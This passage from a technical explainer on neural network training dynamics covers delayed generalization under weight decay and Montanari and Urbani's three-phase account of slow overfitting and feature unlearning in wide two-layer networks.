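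The grids are good evidence for the timing but weaker evidence for the mechanism, because linear models with weight decay have the same 1/(hλ) delay, for the reason shown by the regression above. Pracher and colleagues point out this shared delay and offer separate evidence that features change. In a network learning addition modulo 97, periodic patterns in the tangent kernel kept sharpening between steps 3,000 and 20,000, mostly after training accuracy had levelled off. The equation for Λ also assumes, among other things, that the feedback c is positive and roughly constant and that different directions do not interact.

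### Slow overfitting from small initial weights

Long training can also undo the advantage of small initial weights. In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) studied gradient flow with the squared loss and no weight decay. Their network averages the outputs of N hidden units, each multiplied by a second-layer weight that starts at a₀. Each unit's first-layer weight vector always has length 1, so a₀ is the only initial scale that varies. The targets depend on one direction of the input and contain noise.

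To fit the noise, the second-layer weights need an average size of order √N. Montanari and Urbani use this size divided by √N as a measure of complexity. If a₀ stays fixed as the network gets wider, training has three phases:

- In a time that does not depend on N, the hidden units find the relevant direction. Training and test error fall together.
- Over a much longer period, the training error falls slowly and the test error hardly changes.
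- At times of order N, the second-layer weights become large enough to fit the noise. The training error goes to zero and the test error rises.

In the third phase, the hidden units also lose their alignment with the relevant direction, a process called feature unlearning. The test error ends near that of a method with fixed features. A network that starts in the rich regime and trains until it fits the training data exactly can therefore lose most of the benefit of learning features.

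With a large initialization, where a₀ is of order √N, training mostly skips the first phase. The network learns only the best linear approximation to the target, and the random starting function adds a term to its test error that grows with a₀². Complexity then rises only if it is too low to fit the data. If it starts high enough to do so, the network fits the noise quickly and complexity stays about where it began. Gradient flow thus favours low complexity only when the initial complexity is low.

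Most of these results come from an approximate calculation from statistical physics, which agreed with simulations of two-layer networks. The researchers proved a weaker statement about the delay: when the initialization is small, the gap between training and test error stays small at least until times of order N^(1/4). The late rise in test error is also consistent with Kur and colleagues' finding that fitting noisy labels completely can make predictions worse.

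In this model, the best time to stop training is at the end of the first phase. If the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of weights, a wider network overfits later, so there is more time to stop.
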